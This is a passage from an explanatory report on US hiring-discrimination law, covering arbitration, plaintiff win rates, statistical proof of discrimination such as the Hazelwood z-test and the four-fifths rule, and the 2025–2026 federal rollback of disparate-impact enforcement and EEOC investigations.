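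Applicants who never got a reply have lost even less money, because a reply is only a chance at a job. If one contact in five leads to a job offer, the 21 lost contacts amount to about four lost job offers. To compensate those four people, someone would have to identify them among the 770.

### Arbitration and class waivers

Lawyers can make small claims worthwhile by combining them. If hundreds of applicants sue together, they can share one statistician and one set of records. But persuading a court to allow a large group suit has been harder since *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), and many employers use contracts to prevent group suits.

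An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. A class waiver requires each person to bring a claim alone. Employers can include both in the application form, so an applicant may give up the right to sue before anyone has read her résumé. Saint Clair Adams signed an application with an arbitration clause when he applied to the electronics retailer Circuit City in 1995. The company hired him, and he later sued it for discrimination. In 2001, the Supreme Court held in his case that the federal arbitration statute covers most employment contracts. In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), a dispute over wages, the Court upheld class waivers in employees' arbitration agreements by five votes to four.

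Alexander Colvin's *The Growing Use of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018) used a 2017 survey of private employers to estimate that arbitration clauses covered 56% of nonunion private-sector workers, about 60 million people. About 25 million of them had also waived class claims. Yang and Liu want Congress to ban employers from imposing such agreements and the nondisclosure agreements that keep workers from warning one another.

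Supporters of arbitration reply that it is quicker and simpler than court, which should help people whose claims are too small for a lawsuit. The evidence is mixed. In an earlier study of 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007, Colvin found that workers won 21.4% of those that an arbitrator decided, with a median award of $36,500. Those figures cover all kinds of employment disputes, and the cases may differ from those that go to court. Arbitration is also private, which makes it harder for the next applicant to learn that someone has already proved discrimination by the same employer.

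Lawyers have sometimes made class waivers expensive for companies by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, each with fees the company has to pay. This works for drivers who all know they were underpaid, but a lawyer can't easily recruit thousands of rejected applicants who don't know that race affected their treatment.

In 2022, Congress exempted sexual harassment and sexual assault claims from compulsory arbitration, but it did not exempt hiring claims. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a worker's arbitration agreement does not bind the EEOC, which can still sue the employer and seek money for that worker.

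### How often plaintiffs win

The best-known studies of court outcomes are now mainly of historical interest. In *Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs in Federal Court* (2009), Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab used federal courts' administrative records of civil cases that ended between 1979 and 2006. Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs won 15% of employment-discrimination cases and 51% of other cases. On appeal, employers who had lost at trial got the result reversed about 41% of the time, compared with 9% for workers who had lost.

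That 15% excludes settlements, the most common outcome. *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (Laura Beth Nielsen, Robert Nelson and Ryon Lancaster, 2010) covers them in a random sample of 1,788 federal employment-discrimination cases filed between 1988 and 2003. Half settled early and another 8% settled later. Courts dismissed 19% and ended 18% at summary judgment. Only 6% went to trial, where plaintiffs won about one in three. The median known settlement was modest, at about $30,000.

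The low success rate in court doesn't prove that judges or juries treat workers unfairly. An employer with damaging emails in its files has a strong reason to settle, which would leave weaker cases for the courts. Some claims must also be mistaken. Yet strong cases settle early in other areas of law too, and plaintiffs there won far more often. Settlement can explain the gap only if employers are better than other defendants at settling their worst cases, or if more of the remaining claims are weak. The difference on appeal is harder to explain by settlement, although it might partly reflect juries that were too generous to workers.

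The EEOC reports that 17.5% of the charges resolved in fiscal 2025 ended favorably for the worker. This newer figure is no easier to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the other charges were weak and how many were sound but impossible to prove.

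## Proving discrimination from group statistics

A Black applicant can seldom prove that an employer ignored her application because of her race, even when the employer certainly discriminates. A court can learn more from statistics on everyone the employer considered, and plaintiffs use these in two kinds of case. In a pattern-or-practice case, they use them as evidence that the employer intentionally treats groups differently. In a disparate-impact case, they use them to show that a particular rule or test excludes a larger share of one group than another.

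### Statistics as evidence of intent

The Supreme Court explained how to prove a pattern or practice of discrimination in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The Justice Department had sued a national trucking company whose long-distance drivers were its best-paid drivers. In 1971 only 13 of the 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or had Spanish surnames, although those groups made up about 9% of the company's workforce. The government also presented more than 40 individual accounts of discrimination.

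The government had to show that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure" rather than a series of isolated acts, and the Court held that the government had done so. The company objected to comparisons between its workforce and the general population. With one exception, however, it had employed no regular Black long-distance driver until 1969, and the Court answered that no refinement of the statistics could explain away "the inexorable zero".

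Once a court finds a pattern or practice of discrimination, it presumes that the employer discriminated against each member of the group who applied and was turned down, unless the employer proves otherwise. In the earlier example, 749 of the 770 Black applicants who heard nothing would have heard nothing even without discrimination. After the finding, the employer has to prove that an applicant was one of those 749, instead of her having to prove that she was one of the other 21. Federal appeals courts have generally reserved the pattern-or-practice method for the government and for class actions. Someone suing alone can offer the same statistics as evidence of pretext, but she still has to prove that the employer discriminated against her.

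Few employers have a record as stark as the trucking company's. Four weeks after that company's case, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered a suburban district near St. Louis that had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. Whether 15 suggests discrimination depends on how many Black teachers the district would have hired if it had ignored race, and on how much that number could vary by chance.

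If a share *p* of the area's qualified teachers is Black, a district that hires *n* teachers without regard to race should hire about *np* Black teachers. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the shortfall by it gives the number of standard deviations, *z*:

*z* = (*np* − number hired) ÷ √(*np*(1 − *p*))

Black teachers made up 15.4% of all teachers in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county. At that rate, the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers. It hired 15, a shortfall of 6.5 standard deviations. But the city's schools were trying to keep their staff half Black, so including the city arguably overstated how many Black teachers were available to suburban districts. Without the city, the share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was only 1.7 standard deviations.

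The Court said that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would undercut the idea that hiring was random with respect to race. The same 15 teachers could be strong or weak evidence depending on the area used for comparison, so the Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which area to use.

When race makes no difference, chance produces a gap of two standard deviations or more about 5% of the time. The probability that an employer with such a gap discriminated also depends on how common discrimination is among employers, so the 5% figure does not imply a 95% chance that this employer did. A gap can also have causes other than chance or discrimination. One group may have more experience, for example, so experts for the two sides often argue about which qualifications to adjust for.

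### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

If the employer's records show who applied, a court can compare the groups' selection rates directly. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer that selects 30% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants fails the rule, because 22 is about 73% of 30.

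The rule takes no account of chance, for which statisticians use a version of the *Hazelwood* test:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. With 100 applicants in each group, *p* is 0.26, the denominator is 0.062, and *z* is 0.08 ÷ 0.062, or about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With 1,000 applicants in each group, *z* is about 4.1, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 10,000.

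| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 22% | 100 | 0.73 | Fails | 1.3 |
| 30% and 22% | 1,000 | 0.73 | Fails | 4.1 |
| 50% and 45% | 5,000 | 0.90 | Passes | 5.0 |

The employer in the last row passes the four-fifths rule even though chance almost certainly doesn't explain its gap. But with enough applicants, even a trivial gap will exceed two standard deviations. Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than one-fifth can count if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. Courts don't have to follow the four-fifths rule, and many give more weight to statistical significance.

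The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. Suppose a background check clears 97% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants. It rejects Black applicants more than three times as often as white applicants, but the ratio of the pass rates is 0.93, which looks harmless.

The four-fifths rule would miss the average gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers, because contact rates of roughly 25% and 23% give a ratio of 0.92, above the rule's 0.8 threshold. At those rates, a plaintiff would need about 3,300 applicants in each group for the expected gap to reach two standard deviations. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, unlike the fictitious ones in the experiment.

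### Disparate impact from *Griggs* to the 1991 act

The power company in *Griggs* required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled that good intentions do not make a requirement lawful if it operates as a "built-in headwind" for a group and has no significant relation to the job.

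In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win by requiring workers to identify the specific practice behind a disparity and to prove that the employer had no adequate justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of proving justification back to the employer but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

A plaintiff today must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

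Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to lift 100 pounds, and 80% of men and 40% of women pass. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.5, and with a few hundred applicants, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The warehouse might defend the test by showing that workers who pass it have fewer injuries. If its heaviest box weighs 50 pounds, a rejected woman could propose a 50-pound test that predicts injuries just as well. The warehouse would then have to adopt the lighter test or lose the case.

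Many employers fail earlier, because they have no evidence that their test predicts anything. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not connect to the work, although many of them had already done the job successfully. The EEOC obtained relief for the women in 2021.

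The 1991 act makes an exception if a plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then treat the whole process as one practice. This matters when an employer combines interviews, tests and references without recording what each contributed to the decision.

Remedies for disparate impact are narrower than for disparate treatment. A court that finds disparate impact under Title VII can order back pay and forbid the practice but can't award damages, according to the Congressional Research Service. A lawyer working for a share of the proceeds therefore has even less reason to take a disparate-impact case for one rejected applicant.

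Age cases follow different rules. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that workers can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but the employer can defend itself by showing only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have since ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring these claims.

### *Inclusive Communities* and housing

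In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit alleged that a state agency reinforced segregation by giving too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in mostly Black neighborhoods and too few to projects in white suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, compared with 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white.

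Under the ruling, a plaintiff must still satisfy a "robust causality requirement" by showing that a specific policy caused the disparity, and defendants must be allowed to explain the interests their policies serve. The Court warned that liability for a statistical gap alone might push housing authorities and developers towards racial quotas.

In 2016 the trial judge dismissed the claim because the nonprofit had not identified a specific neutral policy that caused the gap. It had mainly objected to how the agency used its discretion.

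### Finding the data and choosing the comparison

The employer holds the records needed to calculate selection rates, and a plaintiff can't demand them until her lawsuit has survived a motion to dismiss. To survive that motion in a disparate-impact case, she must allege facts about how a practice affected hundreds of other people. A woman who knows only that she failed a test may be unable to say how often other women failed it.

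Agencies have had one partial source of data on employers. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 workers, and some smaller federal contractors, to report the race and sex of their workforce every year. In July 2026 its commissioners voted two to one to propose ending the reports (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a way of finding patterns. The reports cover a company's employees but not the applicants it rejects, so they could seldom prove discrimination in hiring, though investigators could use them to decide where to look.

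The selection guidelines also require employers to keep records on applicants. In June 2026, the White House office that oversees federal paperwork extended its approval of this requirement until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). But the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind the requirement, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*.

Even with complete records, people can disagree about the right comparison. The outcome of *Hazelwood* depended on whether the comparison included the city of St. Louis. In *Wards Cove*, the workers compared the mostly nonwhite staff of an Alaskan salmon cannery with the mostly white staff in its better-paid jobs, who included accountants and boat captains. The Supreme Court held that the relevant comparison was with people qualified to do those jobs. Actual applicants are often a better comparison group, but they can mislead too. A company known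 for turning away Black workers may receive applications from only the most determined and best-qualified Black candidates, and then hire them at a respectable rate.

### *Dukes* and managers' discretion

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who had worked for the retailer tried to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. Women held roughly 70% of the hourly jobs in its stores but 33% of the management jobs. Local managers had wide discretion over pay and promotion, and the plaintiffs argued that the company's policy of giving managers this discretion was itself discriminatory.

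The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the women's claims had too little in common for a single class action. The majority wrote that leaving decisions to local managers is "just the opposite of a uniform employment practice". It also found the evidence insufficient, reasoning that a regional pay gap could come from just a few stores. The plaintiffs had about 120 sworn accounts of discrimination, one for every 12,500 class members, whereas the government in *Teamsters* had offered about one for every eight.

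*Dukes* concerns who can sue together and does not exempt managers' discretion from the law. In 1988 the Court had allowed disparate-impact challenges to subjective decisions, and *Dukes* left that ruling in place. The class-action rules also don't apply to the EEOC when it sues. But private plaintiffs now need something that connects the managers' decisions. Black brokers at Merrill Lynch managed this in 2012, when a federal appeals court let them sue as a class over company-wide policies on forming teams and distributing clients' accounts. (Software that scores every applicant in the same way may be easier to identify as one practice.)

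The ruling leaves a problem for anyone investigating a large employer. If a hundred managers each slightly favor white applicants, the total disparity can be large even if no single manager's gap is statistically significant. Combining their decisions reveals the disparity, but the company will answer that the combined figure does not describe any one person's conduct.

### The federal withdrawal

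Federal agencies used to bring some of the disparate-impact cases that individuals couldn't afford. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order required the EEOC's chair to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on that theory.

The EEOC then closed charges based only on disparate impact, under a directive of September 15, 2025 (National Law Review, *Final Impact?*, 2025). The main exception was for charges that staff could resolve with a finding of no reasonable cause. The agency also said it would not start or continue disparate-impact lawsuits.

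Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged the closures. Her 2023 charge alleged that Amazon's delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more than men. The EEOC had begun to investigate but closed her charge on September 29. She sued the agency in October, arguing that Title VII entitled her to an investigation and an attempt at conciliation. On November 25 a federal judge dismissed the case because Cross had not shown an injury that a court could recognize, and because she could still sue Amazon herself. The judge did not decide whether the EEOC may refuse to investigate an entire category of charges. The docket listed no appeal by July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*.

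The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written at the EEOC's request. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, did not declare Title VII's disparate-impact provision unconstitutional. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are, and that the provision itself survives only if courts and agencies read it narrowly:

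- An employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.
- A plaintiff must show from the first court filing onwards that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must also prove that an equally effective alternative exists, taking account of cost and other burdens.

The last condition reverses much of current law, under which a worker can win without proposing an alternative if the employer can't justify its practice. The Office of Legal Counsel would require the worker to propose an alternative in every case, and the employer would win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

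The office also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, although they closely resemble the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. It reconciles this view with the decision by pointing to signs of deliberate discrimination at Duke Power, such as rigidly segregated jobs and a new test requirement that began on the day Title VII took effect. On this account, Griggs won because the company appeared to have discriminated intentionally, even though the trial court had found that it hadn't.

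The opinion led to several changes. On June 29 the EEOC rescinded 1979 guidelines that encouraged voluntary affirmative action (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules.

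The EEOC also plans to repeal the Uniform Guidelines, and with them the four-fifths rule. It has sent the repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but has not yet completed it. Repeal would remove the standard employers have used since 1978 to check their own hiring, along with detailed instructions for showing that a test predicts performance. The Office of Legal Counsel considers those instructions onerous. For one common method, it counts 34 items of documentation that the guidelines call essential. Courts could still compare selection rates and test for significance without the guidelines.

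If HUD repeals its disparate-impact regulations as proposed, courts will have to decide how to judge these housing claims without HUD's framework, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. They will still have to follow *Inclusive Communities*.

The law on lending has changed more, because the CFPB's rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims is already in force. The Supreme Court has never decided that question, so a borrower could ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. However, the act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The Fair Housing Act still lets mortgage borrowers bring these claims, but it does not cover car loans or credit cards.

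Other agencies have moved to drop their disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race or national origin in federally funded programs. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Supreme Court doesn't allow private disparate-impact suits under Title VI, so once an agency drops its rule, nobody else can enforce it.

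### What plaintiffs can still use

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), written for employers, notes that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts. NWLC, a women's legal advocacy group, agrees, and warns in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) that employers who follow the opinion "do so at their own risk".

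That risk could shrink if the EEOC writes the Justice Department's view into formal guidance. Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on the commission's written interpretation of the law, even against a private lawsuit. Employers lost that protection for affirmative action when the EEOC rescinded the 1979 guidelines. New guidance treating aptitude tests as presumptively lawful might give them a similar defense against lawsuits by rejected applicants.

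A plaintiff in a state with its own disparate-impact law can also sue under that law, which avoids the dispute over what Title VII means. State law would not help if a constitutional ruling against disparate-impact claims applied to states too.

The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination and cites *Teamsters* with approval. An employer that consistently prefers white applicants to equally qualified Black ones could therefore still face a federal pattern-or-practice case, even under the administration's reading of the law.

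### The constitutional dispute

The Constitution generally forbids the government to treat people differently by race or to make others do so. Critics say that disparate impact law breaks the second part of this rule. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and defending one in court is slow and expensive. An employer can avoid this by keeping its hiring rates similar across groups, which may mean favoring some applicants because of their race. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress can't use the threat of lawsuits to cause discrimination that it couldn't order directly.

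Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven threw out its firefighters' promotion exam. Justice Scalia wrote there that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would have to come sooner or later. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants courts to read Title VII the same way.

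Defenders reply that the law forbids only unjustified disparities. An employer whose test predicts performance can keep using it, even if results differ by race, unless a less discriminatory test would work equally well. Burrows adds that the law also protects white workers and men, and that *Callais* concerned a voting district drawn by race, not a race-neutral rule against useless job requirements. NWLC points out that removing an unjustified barrier helps everyone it excluded. If an employer stops checking credit histories for a job that has nothing to do with money, white applicants with unpaid student loans benefit too.

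Much of this disagreement is about how employers behave. A company worried about a test could replace it, study whether it predicts performance or quietly adjust whom it hires. Only the last treats applicants differently by race, and *Ricci* makes that riskier because the applicants who lose out can sue. A small company may still find adjusting its hiring cheaper than a validation study. Neither the Office of Legal Counsel nor NWLC offers data on how often employers do each.

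Disparate-impact cases are hard to win, which weakens the critics' claim that the law coerces employers into adopting quotas, since employers who rarely lose have less reason to adopt them. It also weakens the defenders' claim that the law gives employers a strong incentive to fix bad tests. Anyone who believes that disparate-impact liability has greatly improved hiring practices must accept that it puts real pressure on employers, and then show that they mostly respond by choosing better criteria rather than adopting quotas.

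The Office of Legal Counsel's reading also fits the statute's wording poorly. The statute requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job-related for the particular position, a burden Congress restored in 1991 after the Supreme Court had shifted it away from employers. Presuming that whole categories of tests are job-related removes much of that burden. Courts can adopt a narrow reading to avoid a constitutional problem only if the text allows it, so a court that agreed with the office about the Constitution but not about the text might have to strike the provision down. Age claims would probably survive, because the Constitution gives age much weaker protection than race, and the office expressly left them out of its opinion.

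### The school admissions case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. It will decide whether someone who challenges a "facially neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory" must prove that the group allegedly targeted suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool" (full question in Somin 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*).

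The case concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents say the district changed its admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American students. Under the current policy, students qualify for a lottery by scoring high enough on standardized tests, but students at wealthier schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. The district calls this a "colorblind lottery". The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit because Asian American students' share of admissions was still no lower than their share of applications (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026).

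The parents argue that this comparison would let a government set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. If they win, their lawsuit could resume, but they would still have to prove that the district intended to discriminate. Somin, who supports them, argues that evidence of a discriminatory motive should be enough to require the government to justify its policy.

The parents allege intentional discrimination by a public body, and the question before the Court is what statistical harm, if any, they must show. The Court has not agreed to decide whether Title VII's disparate-impact provision is constitutional, but its ruling could affect disparate-impact law indirectly. A public employer that replaces a test because too few Black applicants pass it has adopted a neutral policy with a racial goal. If the parents win, white or Asian American applicants might find it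 easier to challenge the new test, even when it predicts job performance as well as the old one.

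## What agencies can investigate without a complaint

A federal agency can demand an employer's hiring records before anyone sues, and sometimes before anyone complains, while a private plaintiff can't demand them until her lawsuit is well under way. But agencies seldom investigate without a complaint. In fiscal 2025, the EEOC opened 66 investigations on its own initiative and received more than 88,000 new charges.

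### Commissioner's charges

Title VII doesn't let the EEOC investigate an employer until someone has filed a charge, as NT Lakis explains, but one of the agency's own commissioners can file it. Commissioners can also file charges under the laws on disability, genetic information and pregnancy.

A field office that notices a second problem while investigating a first can propose a commissioner charge. Any outside person or organization can also suggest one, according to the EEOC's *Commissioner Charges*, so a group that had tested an employer with matched applications could send in its results. The agency passes a field office's proposal from one commissioner to the next until one signs it, and drops it if none does. A commissioner can also act without a proposal and without telling colleagues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Commissioner-Initiated Bias Probes Spiked at EEOC in 2023* (2024).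 The charge has to state facts and dates, but since 1972 the commissioner hasn't needed reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, because the investigation is supposed to determine that.

A field office then investigates the charge as it would a worker's, with the same powers and possible outcomes, so it can subpoena the records of everyone who applied. The commissioner who signed the charge takes no part in deciding whether there is reasonable cause.

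From fiscal 2015 to 2024, EEOC commissioners signed 169 charges. The agency filed eight lawsuits based on commissioner's charges in those years, though other charges ended in settlements.

### Age and equal pay

The EEOC can investigate age discrimination and unequal pay between men and women without a charge. Congress attached the laws against both to the federal minimum-wage law, which let inspectors examine an employer's records without waiting for a worker to complain. The EEOC took over these powers from the Labor Department under a 1978 reorganization plan.

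According to the EEOC's *Directed Investigations*, a district director opens a "directed investigation" by sending the employer a letter. The investigation runs and ends much like any other, except that the employer can't ask the commission to cancel or narrow a subpoena.

In 2011 the EEOC sued Texas Roadhouse, a restaurant chain, for refusing to hire older people as servers, hosts and bartenders. Apparently nobody had complained before the agency began investigating. A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2017, and the chain, which denied discriminating, then settled for $12 million.

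| Fiscal year | Commissioner's charges | Directed investigations | EEOC lawsuits over discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | 230 | 86 |
| 2017 | 17 | 103 | 184 |
| 2018 | 11 | 78 | 199 |
| 2019 | 9 | 55 | 144 |
| 2020 | 3 | 33 | 93 |
| 2021 | 3 | 43 | 116 |
| 2022 | 29 | 25 | 91 |
| 2023 | 35 | 19 | 143 |
| 2024 | 33 | 30 | 111 |
| 2025 | 17 | 49 | 94 |

From fiscal 2016 to 2019, the EEOC averaged 13 commissioner's charges and about 117 directed investigations a year. Directed investigations have since become much rarer. Between fiscal 2015 and 2024, the agency opened 841 of them and filed only eight lawsuits based on them.

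### Starting from one worker's charge

The EEOC can also use one worker's charge to investigate how the employer treats its other workers. The EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* describes a charge that alleged sexual harassment of dancers at two clubs. The agency subpoenaed the names, contact details, ages and races of other employees. The clubs objected that complying would take 300 hours, but a federal appeals court ordered them to comply in 2025, citing a "generous view of relevance" in EEOC investigations. The court also held that the agency can keep investigating after the worker who filed the charge has sued, a position that two other appeals courts share and one rejects.

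An agency with applicant records can make comparisons that no applicant could. In a suit against Enterprise Leasing Company of Florida, a car-rental firm, the EEOC alleged that people aged 40 or over submitted about 15% of applications for a management trainee job and received fewer than 3% of the offers that led to hires. It also found more than 125 witnesses to age-related questions and remarks. The company settled for $1.8 million in September 2025.

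Most of the EEOC's systemic investigations probably start with a charge that someone filed. The agency resolved 444 systemic investigations in fiscal 2025, but had opened only 54 to 63 investigations on its own initiative in each of the three previous years. Its systemic work therefore shares a weakness of the complaint system, because the EEOC has no charge to expand if nobody at a company suspects discrimination in hiring.

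### Justice Department suits

The Justice Department can bring pattern-or-practice suits against landlords, lenders and public employers without a complaint, and it sends its own testers to investigate housing discrimination.

Lending discrimination cases often begin with a routine bank examination. Federal regulators inspect banks' loan files, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to refer a suspected pattern of discrimination to the Justice Department. A referral from the Federal Reserve led to a case against Countrywide, once among the country's largest mortgage lenders. The department alleged that Countrywide had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees or rates than similar white borrowers, or steered them into costlier loans. The company settled for $335 million in 2011 without admitting the allegations.

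These cases can end in a trial or, more often, in a court-approved settlement that pays victims and changes the defendant's practices. The Justice Department can also drop them, as it did in February 2025 with several disparate-impact suits over hiring tests at police and fire departments.

### The former audits of federal contractors

For decades, a Labor Department program for federal contractors was the closest thing the country had to routine audits of hiring. It was based on Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965. Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write a yearly affirmative action plan comparing their workforce with the qualified people available. They also had to keep records of applicants by race and sex.

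The department selected workplaces for review without a complaint or any suspicion of discrimination. An auditor requested the plan and data on applicants, hires, promotions, dismissals and pay, and then looked for gaps too large to be chance. If the auditor found discrimination, the department negotiated back pay and job offers. If the company refused, the department could take it to an administrative judge, and the final penalty was the loss of government contracts.

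The program reached few workplaces in any year, about 2% according to a 2016 estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Cases could also be slow. A review of a bank in Charlotte, North Carolina, began in 1993, and a judge ordered Bank of America to pay about $2.2 million to rejected Black applicants in 2013. An appeals board later reduced the award.

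President Trump revoked the 1965 order on January 21, 2025. He did not need Congress's approval because the program had never been a statute. Three days later, the acting labor secretary told staff to stop all investigations and enforcement under the order. The Labor Department kept its duties under separate laws that protect disabled workers and veterans. In his new order, Trump accused the program of encouraging "workforce balancing" by race and sex, and he required contractors to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programs.

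The best historical evidence on the program comes from Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017). Miller compared workplaces that became federal contractors at different times between 1978 and 2004. Five years after a workplace first came under the program's rules, the rules had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that the rules prompted employers to improve how they screened applicants, and that employers kept using the better methods afterward.

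The study measures the combined effect of all the obligations, so it can't show how much the audits contributed. The Black share could also have risen because employers stopped discriminating against Black applicants or because they began to favor them, though Miller's explanation suggests better screening. Kline and colleagues tested for discrimination more directly, in an experiment that found smaller gaps in contact rates between white and Black applicants at federal contractors than at other large companies. But contractors differ from other companies in many ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the obligations reduced discrimination.

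### What workforce and mortgage data can reveal

Without audits, agencies depend more on data that companies already report. The EEO-1 form, an annual workforce report that the EEOC has proposed to end, counts employees by sex, race and ethnicity in 10 broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Plaintiffs can demand the forms in lawsuits (Cozen O'Connor, *Is This the End?*).

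An investigator can spot an extreme case from the form. Suppose a warehouse has 200 laborers, eight of them Black, in an area where 20% of qualified workers are Black. The expected number is 40, so the shortfall is 5.7 standard deviations by the *Hazelwood* formula. The form can't show whether the warehouse rejected Black applicants or had very few, so the investigator would have good reason to ask for applicant records.

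Subtler discrimination would barely show up in EEO-1 data. If the warehouse had contacted 25% of white applicants and 23% of equally qualified Black ones, as in the earlier example, and hired from those contacts without regard to race, about 37 of its laborers would be Black instead of 40. That difference is less than half a standard deviation, so an agency could never single out this employer from its EEO-1 form.

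In its July 2026 proposal to stop collecting the forms, the EEOC argues that they are burdensome and unnecessary for enforcement. The agency has also called the reports "potentially unconstitutional", according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. This is a reversal from May 2024, when, as Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Bias Suits Drop in 2024 Despite Move to Democratic Majority* reports, the EEOC sued 15 employers to make them file. Employers still had to file while the proposal was pending, but the agency had not opened its filing portal in May 2026 as expected. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, said it was unclear whether the EEOC would collect the 2025 data at all.

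Mortgage data are much better for this purpose because they include rejected applicants. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most sizable lenders to report each application, and the reports now include the applicant's race, sex and income, along with the lender's decision. The requirement is in a statute, so regulators can adjust its details but only Congress can end it.

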